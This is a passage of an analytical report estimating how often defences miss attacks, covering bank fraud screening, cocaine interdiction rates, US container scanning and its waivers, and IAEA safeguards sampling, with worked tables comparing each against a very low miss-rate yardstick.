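| Chance of fraud | Payments | Fraud losses avoided by refusing all | Cost of refusing the honest ones |
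|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | £50,000 | £2,500 |
| 10% | 5,000 | £50,000 | £22,500 |
| 2% | 25,000 | £50,000 | £122,500 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | £50,000 | £2,497,500 |

The bank does best by refusing the first two groups and approving the others. It then misses half of the 2,000 frauds. Catching the missed half would cost £2.6 million and save £100,000.

Honest customers do get refused, but there is little evidence on how often. In American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*, the payment company Adyen reports that half of merchants experience false declines, but that figure doesn't show how many customers each merchant loses. A bank can reduce the harm to these customers by asking for a passcode instead of refusing the payment. Delesalle and Davey also report a trial which found that sharing details such as a payment's purpose could identify more fraud with fewer false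 alarms.

The level of fraud that suits a bank is probably higher than the level that would be best for everyone, because the formula leaves out losses that fall on others, the victim's distress, and whatever the criminals do with the money.

### Limits or choices

Payment companies choose to accept some fraud. For example, they usually allow contactless payments without a PIN, although requiring one every time would make a stolen card less useful. Contactless fraud cost £46.8 million in 2025. British banks can now set their own contactless limits, and FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* warns that thieves could take more from each card if banks go above the current £100. Some payments in Europe are similarly exempt from strong authentication, and the EBA finds that criminals often target them.

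Worldwide card fraud losses have been fairly stable as a share of spending. Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $21.84 Billion in 2015* (2016) gives 6.21 cents per $100 for 2014 and 6.97 for 2015. Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $27.85 Billion* gives 6.86 cents for 2018, and its *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* gives 6.81 for 2022 and 6.58 for 2023. The 2024 figure was 6.43. This stability is consistent with an industry that has settled on an acceptable cost, but also with banks and criminals improving at the same speed. The British rate fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025, so the worldwide rate is at least not the lowest achievable.

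Digital-only banks are spending far more on fraud prevention, but their losses keep rising, according to PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026). They may be facing more attacks, or getting less protection from each extra pound they spend.

If each fraud cost the invented bank £10,000 instead of £100, its threshold for refusing payments would drop from 4.8% to 0.05%, and it would refuse all four groups. Its miss rate would fall from 50% to zero with the same software, but it would also refuse 529,000 honest payments. A 30% miss rate is therefore poor evidence of how well banks could do if they cared much more about each miss, though how far this applies to catastrophic attacks is a separate question.

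That result depends on the software finding something at least slightly suspicious about every fraud. A payment to a convincing fake investment may look just like a payment to a real one. If the bank can't tell it from any other payment, its chance of being fraud is the average for all payments, about 0.043% in Britain. That is below even the stricter threshold, so the bank would approve it. To stop it, the bank would have to refuse ordinary payments as well.

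## Estimates from seizures: illegal drug interdiction

Bank customers report most thefts, but people who receive smuggled cocaine don't report it, so police and customs services know what they seized and have to estimate what they missed. Estimates of the *interdiction rate* for cocaine (the share seized before it reaches its market) range from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on the assumptions. On the sea and air routes towards the United States, where analysts count individual shipments, American and allied forces stopped about 7% of the shipments they knew of.

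### How analysts estimate the rate

All the cocaine made in a year has to end up somewhere:

made = seized + lost in transit + consumed + added to stocks

Analysts estimate cocaine production by measuring the area of coca fields, mostly from satellite images. They multiply this area by the leaf yield per hectare and by the amount of cocaine that laboratories can extract from a given weight of leaf. The simplest interdiction rate is the weight seized divided by this estimate. American agencies long used a more elaborate method that combined production, consumption and seizures to estimate the flow towards the United States. According to McSweeney, in *Reliable drug war data*, all three inputs were so uncertain that the results were useless for planning operations.

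The best-known global figures come from the World Drug Report of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The 2026 edition covers 2024, when coca grew on a record 385,100 hectares. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* estimates that 4,100 tons of cocaine were made that year, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700. That is about 10.6 kilograms per hectare.

Governments reported seizing 1,424 tons of cocaine in 2020, according to the 2022 edition, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Estimated Worldwide Cocaine Seizures According to UNODC*. UNODC's *Trends in global seizures* reports a 70% rise between 2020 and 2024, which implies about 2,420 tons in 2024. *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds* (Palacios, 2026) reports that Colombia seized about 966 tons, roughly 40% of the world total, which implies a similar total of about 2,400 tons.

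Dividing 2,420 by 4,100 gives an interdiction rate of 59%. The range for production alone moves it between 51% and 64%.

### Purity, double counting and crop yields

The 59% compares seizures, which usually include whatever the traffickers mixed in, with production measured as pure cocaine. UNODC can't correct for the difference accurately because it seldom knows the purity of each consignment.

Some seizures also enter the total twice. The 2012 World Drug Report, quoted by Drug Policy Facts, warned that several agencies or countries often work together on a large seizure at sea, and more than one may report it. Colombia's figures show how much the counting rules could matter. According to Colombia One's *Cocaine Seizures Increase in Colombia, and Venezuela is the Main Route*, the research organisation InSight Crime counted only 279.7 tons seized by Colombia in 2024, compared with the UN's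 figure of 966. InSight Crime separately counts 633 tons that Colombia helped to seize abroad. If the UN's figure includes such seizures, and the partner countries report them too, the world total is too high.

The table shows the effect of some invented corrections, each added to the ones above it except that the last two rows are alternatives.

| Assumption | Seized (tons) | Made (tons) | Interdiction rate |
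|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 2,420 | 4,100 | 59% |
| Seized cocaine is 70% pure | 1,694 | 4,100 | 41% |
| A fifth of the reported weight is double counting | 1,355 | 4,100 | 33% |
| Yields are 25% lower than estimated | 1,355 | 3,075 | 44% |
| Yields are 25% higher than estimated | 1,355 | 5,125 | 26% |

Revisions to yields can be large. UNODC's estimate of cocaine production for 2023 rose 34%, to 3,708 tons, and NDTV reports that updated yield data were one of the two main reasons. The following year, the area under coca grew 2% while estimated production grew about 11%, so most of that increase came from yields.

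Reported seizures can also be too low. McSweeney found that countries on the routes between South America and the United States reported to the UN that they had seized 271 tons from 2012 to 2014. An American database recorded 525 tons seized or destroyed in those countries and nearby waters.

A rough check suggests that something in these figures is badly wrong. If seized cocaine is 70% pure, about 2,400 tons of pure cocaine escaped seizure in 2024. The UN counted 25 million cocaine users in 2023, which works out at 96 grams each. UNODC's *Drug Trafficking and Cultivation* (2026) assumes a typical dose of 100 milligrams, so the average user would be taking two or three doses every day. That is hard to believe, because many users take cocaine only occasionally. Traffickers may hold large stocks or lose a lot in transit, or there may be many more users than the UN thinks. Or production may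 be lower than estimated, which would make the true interdiction rate higher than the table suggests.

The UN's report for 2000 gave interdiction rates for 1998 of 46% for cocaine and 17% for opiates. According to Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy*, the UN considered the cocaine rate so high that it questioned the estimate of cocaine production.

### Known shipments on the way to the United States

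The United States has a better denominator for calculating seizure rates in one part of the trade. Since the early 1990s, its Consolidated Counterdrug Database has recorded individual cocaine shipments through the "transit zone", which covers the Caribbean, Central America, Mexico and the eastern Pacific. The evidence comes from informants, wiretaps, radar and satellites. Officials from the agencies involved meet every three months to review it and reject almost half of the suspected shipments because there is too little evidence that cocaine was on board.

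From fiscal year 2013 to 2018, the database included 17,777 shipments by sea and air. American and allied forces seized or disrupted 1,296 of them, or 7.3%. The commander of US Southern Command, which oversees military operations in the region, told the Senate that the figure for 2018 was 6%. These figures come much closer than the UN's to measuring a miss rate, because they are based on counts of attempted shipments, not estimates of coca yields.

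Other official figures for the same mission are much higher. According to one report McSweeney cites, the military task force running it disrupted 87% of the events it "monitored", but those were only the few shipments that ships or aircraft were already following. The 7% figure is more relevant to an attacker because it measures the chance of being stopped after setting out.

The 7% is a share of shipments and the UN's global rate is a share of weight, which explains part of the gap that McSweeney calls almost an order of magnitude. By weight, McSweeney's figures for 2011 to 2015 show 1,063 tons removed from a flow of 4,224 tons, or 25%. That is probably too high, because the removals include some seizures on land that the flow may not cover. Forces may also stop large loads more often than small ones, which would make the share by weight higher than the share of shipments.

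The database also misses most cocaine hidden in container ships and other commercial vessels, and its coverage is best on routes that forces already watch. If smugglers move to unwatched routes, the database records fewer shipments. This shrinks the denominator, so the rate can rise even if interdiction has not improved. The Coast Guard beat its target in only one year between 2009 and 2018, and GAO attributed that result to this effect.

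Interdiction often fails after detection. In 2018 the task force logged 8,172 alerts about possible shipments, but a plane that finds a speedboat still needs a ship close enough to catch it. GAO blames these failures on ageing ships and aircraft, late replacements and a shortage of staff. Shaw and Melugin (2025) report in *Biden-era Coast Guard failed to ‘consistently’ stop drug smugglers* that Coast Guard vessels were out of service for a combined 2,000 days over three years. The service also had other priorities, and increased the hours its ships and aircraft spent on intercepting migrants by 66% between 2021 and 2023, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026).

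More money may help raise the interdiction rate. gCaptain's *Coast Guard still short on people and ships despite 25 billion funding* describes a funding surge that includes $4.3 billion for nine patrol cutters and $2.3 billion for helicopters. But the $25 billion is for the whole service, so it can't be used to work out what a higher interdiction rate would cost. Past targets are a reason for caution. In 1989 American agencies aimed to intercept 50% of incoming cocaine within ten years, and a year later they raised the goal to 65%.

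The latest campaign, Operation Pacific Viper, had seized more than 215,000 pounds of cocaine by April 2026, according to *Coast Guard Seized Enough Cocaine in Eastern Pacific to Kill 1.4M Americans* (2026). That is about 98 tons in roughly eight months, or 2.4% of the world's production in 2024.

### The strikes on boats since September 2025

Since September 2025, American forces have also been attacking boats they suspect of carrying drugs. The effect on the cocaine supply is unknown. The UN's production and seizure figures stop at 2024, and a sunken cargo can't be weighed or tested. The American database counts destroyed cocaine as removed, but when nothing is seized, analysts estimate the load from the boat's capacity.

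Some weak evidence suggests that supply did not fall. Cavalari, Manjarrés and colleagues (2026), in *InSight Crime's 2025 Cocaine Seizure Round-Up*, conclude from seizures in 2025 that markets were growing in Asia and Oceania. But the strikes covered only the last four months of that year, and traffickers who found the American route more dangerous might have sent more cocaine elsewhere.

### What prices and purity show

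If interdiction removed cocaine that traffickers couldn't replace, buyers would compete for what was left, and retail prices would rise or dealers would dilute the drug. UNODC notes that short-term changes in supply appear in purity first, because street prices tend to be stable. The best measure is therefore the price of a pure gram. If a gram still sells for $100 but its purity drops from 80% to 50%, the price of a pure gram has risen from $125 to $200.

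Cocaine prices have mostly fallen, although interdiction is meant to raise them. A 2001 study for the White House drug policy office, described by McSweeney, found that American wholesale prices fell from about $46 a gram in 1991 to under $30 in 2000, while spending on interdiction rose. Operations had, at best, brief and local effects on prices. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* reports that wholesale prices have more recently fallen in several important transit countries, and estimates that the amount of cocaine left after seizures could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

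Falling cocaine prices are good evidence that interdiction hasn't made the drug scarce, though prices might have fallen further without it.

A large cut in the supply of heroin can take years to reach users. The Afghan government's ban on opium reduced the country's production by 95% in 2023. At a United Nations (2026) briefing, UNODC's head of research said that prices had begun to rise in the region and further away, but that stocks would last until the end of 2026. Flat prices for two or three years after an operation to cut supply would therefore be weak evidence that it had failed.

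Even that test is now hard to run for the United States. UNODC has no purity-adjusted prices for cocaine in the United States after 2018. It has often filled the later years of its unadjusted price series by repeating the last reported value, so a flat line doesn't mean that prices were stable.

### Interdiction as a tax on smugglers

In the 1980s, drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman explained why large seizures might have little effect on users. On their account, interdiction works like a tax. Smugglers lose drugs and boats and must pay their crews for the risk of prison. They pass these costs on to buyers. But cocaine is cheap near its source, so replacing a lost load costs the smuggler much less than the street value that police announce. Most of the retail price comes from the risks and profits of dealers inside the consuming country.

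Let c be the cost of buying and sending a kilogram, and s the share seized. A smuggler has to send 1/(1 − s) kilograms for each one that arrives, so each delivered kilogram costs

c / (1 − s)

In the table, c is $3,000, an invented figure, and a kilogram retails for $100,000 when police seize nothing. Dealers pass on the smuggler's extra cost dollar for dollar.

| Share seized | Kilograms sent for each one delivered | Smuggler's cost | Rise in retail price |
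|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | $3,333 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2 | $6,000 | 3% |
| 90% | 10 | $30,000 | 27% |
| 99% | 100 | $300,000 | 297% |

On these numbers, police could seize half of all cocaine and users would hardly notice. Seizures become a heavy tax only at rates far above any estimate for cocaine.

The result depends on how dealers set their prices. If each dealer adds a percentage to what the last one charged, instead of a fixed amount, doubling the smuggler's cost also doubles the retail price, and a 50% seizure rate would matter a great deal. Growers might also charge more as smugglers bought extra coca to cover their losses. The price evidence above is too affected by rising production to settle which pricing assumption is closer to the truth.

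### Replacement shipments and new routes

High seizure rates can coexist with full supply because growers can plant extra to cover the losses. If police seize half of all drugs produced, traffickers can deliver the same amount as before by producing twice as much. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* reports a correlation of 0.95 between the amounts of cocaine manufactured and seized from 2005 to 2024. This correlation is consistent both with police seizing a roughly constant share of a growing trade and with traffickers making more to replace what they lost.

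The UN was more hopeful in the edition that covered 2021, which said that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained the supply to some extent, according to ThePrint. The estimate that the remaining supply quadrupled by 2024 makes that hard to maintain. *Four takeaways from this year's World Drug Report* (2026), by the campaign group Transform, treats rising seizures as a measure of failure because they reflect a growing market. The total seized can't support either reading alone, since it rises both when police improve and when smugglers send more.

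Traffickers also adapt by moving. McSweeney reports that in 1998 alone they changed their main routes and their types of boat and plane, and spread over an area larger than the contiguous United States. A later modelling study based on the same database concluded that interdiction had made trafficking so widespread.

UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports that cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023. In 2024 traffickers shifted from the big North Sea ports to smaller ones in France, Spain and Portugal, where UNODC's research head thought the risk of interdiction might be lower. European seizures fell that year, and someone who looked only at the seizure figures might have concluded that less cocaine was arriving.

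Buyers and sellers can also switch to a different drug. *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), by IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, cites the World Drug Report's finding that synthetic drugs are cheaper to make, easier to transport and less vulnerable to interdiction than plant-based drugs.

### When a single delivery is the harm

Defenders of interdiction can reply that the seizure rate is the wrong test, because interdiction is meant to raise traffickers' costs and weaken their organisations, and it may do both while most shipments get through. Operation Pacific Viper led to the capture of 160 suspected traffickers as well as the cocaine. Officials also argue that each seized load prevents some overdoses, however small its share of the total. McSweeney objects that some of the cocaine was never going to the United States, and that traffickers adjust the size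 and purity of later shipments to make up for losses. Both objections weaken the claim about overdoses more than the claim about costs, because traffickers still have to pay for replacement loads.

This defence works because the harm from cocaine grows with the amount delivered, and because smugglers, like spammers, want a profit. Neither would be true of someone smuggling a weapon that could kill a city's population. At an interdiction rate of 90%, a cocaine smuggler in the example above just breaks even if a kilogram sells for $30,000 on arrival. An attacker who doesn't need a profit could send ten independent shipments against the same defence and would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. At the 7% interdiction rate that forces achieved in the transit zone, a single shipment would have a 93% chance of arriving.

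Raising costs would still stop attackers who could afford only one or two attempts. Arrests might also achieve more against them than against drug gangs. Cocaine profits attract replacements for captured smugglers, but a group may have nobody to replace the one person who can build a weapon. However, a seizure rate by weight probably overstates the chance of catching that weapon, because large seizures at sea make up much of the world total and an attacker might need to move only a single package.

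## Inspection records: shipping containers and the 100% scanning law

Customs services can't count the smuggled shipments they miss, but they know how many containers they inspect. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) takes X-ray or gamma-ray images of about 2% of the containers that reach the United States by sea. A 2007 law requires every such container to be imaged before it leaves for the United States, but nineteen years later CBP is still far from meeting that requirement. Even if every container were imaged, CBP wouldn't know how often an inspection finds what a smuggler has hidden.

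### The checks a container may meet

| Check | What it can reveal | Share of containers arriving by sea |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting from documents | Unknown shippers, or details that don't fit together | 100% |
| Radiation portal | Radioactive material without heavy shielding | 100%, mostly on arrival |
| X-ray or gamma-ray imaging | Unexpected shapes, or shielding | About 2% |
| Opening by hand | Most contraband, if officers look in the right place | Uncertain, probably a few percent at most |

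GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) explains that CBP must receive cargo details at least 24 hours before loading, and uses them to pick out high-risk shipments. At 61 foreign ports, which handle 72% of US-bound cargo by volume, CBP staff can ask local customs officers to scan or open a suspicious container. If the officers refuse, CBP can forbid the shipping line from loading it.

Nearly all radiation scanning happens after the ship has docked, as the container leaves the American port. Harmless cargo such as ceramic tiles can set off the alarm, so officers use a handheld device to identify the source. A smuggler can block the radiation with shielding, but the shielding may show up in an image of the container.

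The 2% figure for imaging is for fiscal year 2024 and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). Lawson, Bersin and colleagues (2024), in *Ports of the Future*, put the share at about 1% and say that inspection rates at sea have fallen over the past decade. Chirls, in *Mid-term money-saver*, reports that CBP "physically inspects" 3–5% of containers. That is hard to reconcile with 2%, because officers normally image a container before deciding whether to open it. The higher figure may include containers that officers only imaged, or ones they opened for other reasons, such as looking for pests.

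Sabatino (2026), a CBP official, told Congress in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* that officers had scanned over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025. Very few of these can have been sea containers, because about 12 million arrive each year and a 2% scanning rate would cover only 240,000 of them.

### The pilot ports

The 2007 law bars a container from entering the United States unless it was imaged and scanned for radiation at a foreign port before loading. The deadline was July 2012. Congress wanted the scanning done abroad because containers can sit in an American port for days before they reach a detector at the exit, which might find a nuclear bomb too late. A former official told Lawson and colleagues that scanning on arrival had in effect "brought the bomb to Los Angeles", but noted that there had never been a bomb.

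Congress had already ordered a pilot programme in 2006. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) gives the results for the five ports that began scanning.

| Port | US-bound containers, fiscal 2008 | Average share imaged during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, Britain | 20,687 | 56% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |
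| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |

Weighted by 2008 traffic, the five ports imaged an average of about 13% of their US-bound containers. Qasim did best partly because all its US-bound containers passed through one gate and the port gave up five acres for the equipment, according to Defense Daily. Few large ports could do the same. About half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers and 87% of Singapore's arrive on one ship and leave on another, so they needn't pass through a gate.

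The large ports also never tried to scan everything. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and stopped after 16 months. Busan allowed it at one of eight, and Singapore withdrew before starting. The 3% and 5% figures are therefore better evidence of how little scanning these ports agreed to than of how much they could have done.

Scanning a container took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, scanning Hong Kong's US-bound containers would have kept about seven lanes busy day and night. That is fewer than one lane per terminal, so space and extra handling were probably bigger obstacles than scanning time. Equipment also broke down and produced poor images, and officials at five of the seven ports that had signed up worried about the safety of drivers and port workers near the imaging machines. British customs withdrew its staff from Southampton after six months because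 the work kept them from other duties, such as finding drugs.

By 2012, CBP had cut the programme to a single port, as GAO told Congress that year.

### The waivers

The law lets the secretary of homeland security postpone the deadline by two years at a time, with no limit on renewals. The secretary has to certify that at least two of six conditions hold. The conditions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, include too many false alarms, ports where the equipment can't be installed, serious harm to trade, and scanners that can't automatically flag suspicious cargo.

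Janet Napolitano issued the first extension in May 2012, citing harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Jeh Johnson issued a second in 2014 and called compliance "highly improbable", SecurityInfoWatch reported. A third extension moved the deadline to 2018.

The requirement is still in the U.S. Code, but Congress and CBP have shifted their attention elsewhere. In 2018, Congress told the department to seek proposals at least every five years for better scanning at American ports. CBP has concentrated on land crossings, where it aimed to scan 40% of passenger vehicles and 70% of commercial vehicles on the southwest border by the end of September 2026. Sabatino's testimony includes no comparable target for sea cargo.

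### Why coverage is not detection

Suppose CBP chooses containers at random. Let c be the share it inspects (the coverage) and d the chance that an inspection finds contraband when it is there. The chance of catching a given shipment is then

c × d

If CBP inspects 5% of containers and finds 90% of the contraband in them, it catches 4.5% of contraband shipments and misses 95.5%. Ten independent shipments would all get through 63% of the time (0.955¹⁰). At the current inspection rate of 2%, they would all get through 83% of the time.

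The 90% figure is invented, and the real one may be much lower. The real figure also depends on what the smuggler is hiding. Lawson and colleagues list imaging as a way to find guns and moderate to large loads of drugs, but not infectious material, which officers can sometimes find by looking and then testing. If d is close to zero for a vial of virus, imaging every container would hardly improve the chance of finding it.

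To meet the 0.005% yardstick, c × d would have to be at least 99.995%. CBP would need to inspect virtually every container and miss at most one hidden weapon in 20,000. The radiation portals have the necessary coverage, but that doesn't show how often they would detect a well-shielded bomb. Nobody has ever intercepted a nuclear weapon in a container, so there is no operational record from which to estimate the detection rate.

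Equipment failures also limit coverage. *Border Security*, the 2026 testimony by GAO's Benedict, reports that CBP's large scanners were available 90% of the time on average in fiscal year 2024, against a target of 95%. If containers went through unscanned whenever a scanner was down, about 90% would be scanned under a law requiring 100%.

### What targeting adds, and how a smuggler can defeat it

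Customs officers target containers rather than choosing them at random, so c in the formula becomes the chance that they inspect the smuggler's container. That chance can be far higher than the share of all containers they inspect. The table keeps d at 90%, and all its inputs are invented except the current 2%.

| How officers choose | Chance of inspecting the smuggler's container | Chance of catching it | Chance that all ten shipments pass | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
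|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at random | 2% | 1.8% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 5% at random | 5% | 4.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Good targeting | 50% | 45% | 0.25% | 99.97% |
| Targeting that trusts the smuggler's shipper | 0.5% | 0.45% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Every container | 100% | 90% | One in 10 billion | 65% |

Good targeting would catch ten times as many smugglers as randomly inspecting 5% of containers, perhaps with no more inspections. But an attacker who needs only one of ten tries to succeed would still almost certainly get through.

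Targeting also relies on information from the people it is meant to catch. Lawson and colleagues point out that a false or vague cargo description can make targeting useless, and that officers are unlikely to find contraband in a shipment declared as "Freight of All Kinds". If the documents fool the targeting software, the container probably won't be imaged either, so the same description can defeat both layers, which undermines the idea that they are independent.

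Smugglers can also avoid inspection by using a company that CBP trusts. Members of its Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism agree to security standards and get fewer inspections in return. CBP visits them within a year of certifying them, then rechecks their security every four years. A smuggler could bribe an employee of a member company, or hide drugs in one of the company's containers without its knowledge. A patient smuggler could send harmless containers through several companies, then use whichever was inspected least.

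Random checks limit how much a smuggler can gain by using a trusted shipper. If officers inspected 10% of every company's containers at random, a smuggler would face at least a 9% chance of being caught, however trusted the shipper. Lawson and colleagues want 10–15% of seaborne containers to be imaged within five years, with the imaging concentrated on shippers outside trusted networks. They estimate that perhaps 98% of those shippers' containers now go uninspected, which gives companies little reason to earn CBP's trust. Their plan would give them more reason, but it would also make a trusted company more useful to a smuggler unless the trusted ports and shipping lines did the scanning themselves, as the plan proposes.

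It is hard to tell how well CBP's targeting works now. In 2015 the agency set a goal of inspecting 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and containerised cargo, but Benedict reports that it has not clearly defined "high-risk" or published results. An agency can reach 100% by calling fewer containers high-risk. GAO also found in 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed whether its layers of maritime security were effective.

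### Whether full scanning would be worth the cost

The case for the law is that a single nuclear bomb could do more damage than decades of scanning would cost. Studies cited by GAO in 2009 estimated that an attack on an American port with a weapon of mass destruction would cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion. In 2016, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of scanning.

Dividing the cost of scanning by the damage from an attack gives the reduction in the chance of an attack needed to break even. For example, if an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, $10 billion of scanning must lower the chance of an attack by one percentage point to break even. The table shows this reduction for three options in CBO's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, without adjusting for inflation between the two sets of estimates.

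| Where every container is imaged | Cost over ten years | Reduction needed if damage is $1 trillion | Reduction needed if damage is $58 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 American container ports | $4–8 billion | 0.4–0.8 points | 7–14 points |
| The 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion | 1.2–2.2 points | 21–38 points |
| All 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion | 2.2–3.2 points | 38–55 points |

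Supporters of scanning containers abroad have a reasonable case if they expect an attack to cause damage near $1 trillion and think the chance of an attack by container is at least a few percent per decade. If they expect damage of $58 billion, the case is very weak. Imaging containers in America is much cheaper, but it might not protect the port where the bomb arrives.

Scanning also has to prevent an attack, not just divert it to another route. CBO lists trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts and aircraft among the alternatives. The Heritage Foundation's *One Hundred Percent Cargo Scanning and Cargo Seals* calls full scanning an "easily bypassed bottleneck" that would give people a false sense of security. Drug smuggling provides some evidence that scanners can be bypassed. One person told Lawson and colleagues that in the week after new scanners arrived at a crossing on the Mexican border,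 seizures there fell to zero, while Border Patrol seizures nearby rose several thousand percent. That is a single anecdote, and a nuclear bomb is harder to move than a bag of drugs, so closing the easiest route might still stop some attackers.

Foreign governments object to the law as well. In 2008 the members of the World Customs Organization unanimously warned that it could cause unreasonable delays, and the European Parliament called for its repeal. CBO estimates that the total cost would rise to between $27 billion and $63 billion if other countries demanded the same scanning of American exports.

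Officials and shippers also argue that taking more images is pointless if nobody can review them. Officials at all four field offices that GAO visited said they sometimes had too few people to use their new scanners at land crossings fully. But reviewing 12 million images a year at five minutes each would take a million hours, or the work of roughly 560 full-time officers. The CBP office that runs the ports has nearly 34,000 staff, so reviewing the images would be expensive but feasible.

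False alarms would be harder to manage. If officers flagged 5% of harmless containers, they would have to unpack or otherwise clear about 600,000 a year. Officers who almost never see a bomb might also stop looking carefully, as airport screeners seem to.

### Automated image analysis

Software that reads the images could reduce the work, but there is little evidence yet of how well it performs at ports. CBP has been developing programs that look for anomalies and send the most suspicious images to officers first. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that the agency had not yet put these programs into use. In January 2026, Sabatino testified that CBP had set aside more than $1 billion for new scanners, artificial intelligence and related work, partly to reduce manual review. The testimony included no detection or false-alarm rates.

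Smugglers may already be adapting to the scanners by wrapping drugs in carbon paper and foil to hide them from basic X-rays, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. An interviewee suggested to Lawson and colleagues that criminal groups may also buy the same equipment as CBP and practise against it, much as malware authors test their files on antivirus products.

The benefit of the software would depend on whether officers still looked at the images it cleared. If it cleared 95% of 12 million images and officers reviewed only the rest, their workload would drop to 600,000 images. But they would never see a weapon in a cleared image, so the software's miss rate would have to be below 0.005%. To show that, the software would have to detect hidden weapons in 60,000 test images without a miss. A laboratory could generate that many images far more easily than undercover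 testers could ship 60,000 dummy bombs.

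## Designed detection probabilities: nuclear safeguards and nuclear security

Customs officers can't tell how many hidden shipments get past them, but nuclear inspectors choose a miss rate they are willing to accept, then work out how much checking it takes to achieve it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. Even at 90%, the miss rate is 10%, or 2,000 times the yardstick of 0.005%.

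Nuclear material needs protection from two kinds of opponent. *Safeguards*, which the IAEA runs, aim to detect a government that secretly diverts material from peaceful use to make a bomb. *Security*, which each country runs for itself, aims to stop thieves and terrorists. Safeguards may still work well if they detect a diversion a week after it happens, but security has to detect a theft in time to stop it.

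### What inspectors try to detect

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one bomb can't be ruled out. This amount allows for material lost during manufacture. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share.

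| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either material inside spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
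| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Unsafeguardable*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research group, cites the one-month goal, which is longer than the time needed to shape bomb parts from metal. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back. It would need to have built and tested everything else beforehand, as the IAEA's time estimates assume.

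The significant quantities may also be too large. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Negligence* (2018) puts the minimum for a bomb at about seven pounds of plutonium, or 3.2 kg. If that is right, a state could divert enough for two bombs without reaching the amount inspectors plan to detect.

### How many items inspectors check

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. To get 8 kg, a state could empty ten cans and fill them with something else. Inspectors choose cans at random and measure what is inside.

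If they check n of the N cans, any particular false can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all d false cans escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors will accept, gives the IAEA's sampling formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If ten of 200 cans are false and the accepted miss rate is 10%, n is 41.1. The IAEA rounds up, so inspectors would check 42 cans. The table gives the results for the IAEA's three usual levels and, for comparison, the yardstick.

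| Planned detection probability | Cans to check if 10 are false | Cans to check if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% ("low") | 5 | 40 |
| 50% ("medium") | 14 | 100 |
| 90% ("high") | 42 | 180 |
| 99.995% (the yardstick) | 126 | 200 |

When ten cans are false, meeting the yardstick would take three times as many checks as a 90% chance of detection. The amount the inspectors want to detect matters almost as much. If they lowered it from 8 kg to 3.2 kg, a state would need to empty only four cans, and a 90% chance of detection would require 88 checks.

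A state that knows how inspectors sample could do better than emptying whole cans, for example by taking 40 grams from every can. Any can the inspectors chose would then have plutonium missing, but they would have to detect a shortfall of only 5%. Inspectors therefore give most of the sample a quick test that finds empty or dummy items, and measure a smaller number precisely.

Measurement mistakes can make the real detection probability lower than planned. If inspectors checked 42 cans but recognised a false one only 80% of the time, their chance of missing all ten would rise from about 9% to 16%. At that recognition rate, they would fall short of the yardstick if the state had emptied only one or two cans, even if they measured every can once.

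The glossary lists other tricks, such as forging records, installing dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Inspectors respond by visiting several plants at once or arriving at short notice on random dates. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, which ideally reveal any attempt to move the material.

### From fixed rules to plans for each state

Between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA drew up criteria that fixed how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. For these criteria, the agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, regardless of what inspectors knew about its industry.

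Since the early 2000s, the agency has been replacing these uniform rules with a plan for each state. Its analysts work out the technically plausible ways for that state to obtain one significant quantity. They then set targets, such as the probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time, and choose inspections to meet them. The state's technical abilities and its record of cooperation affect the plan.

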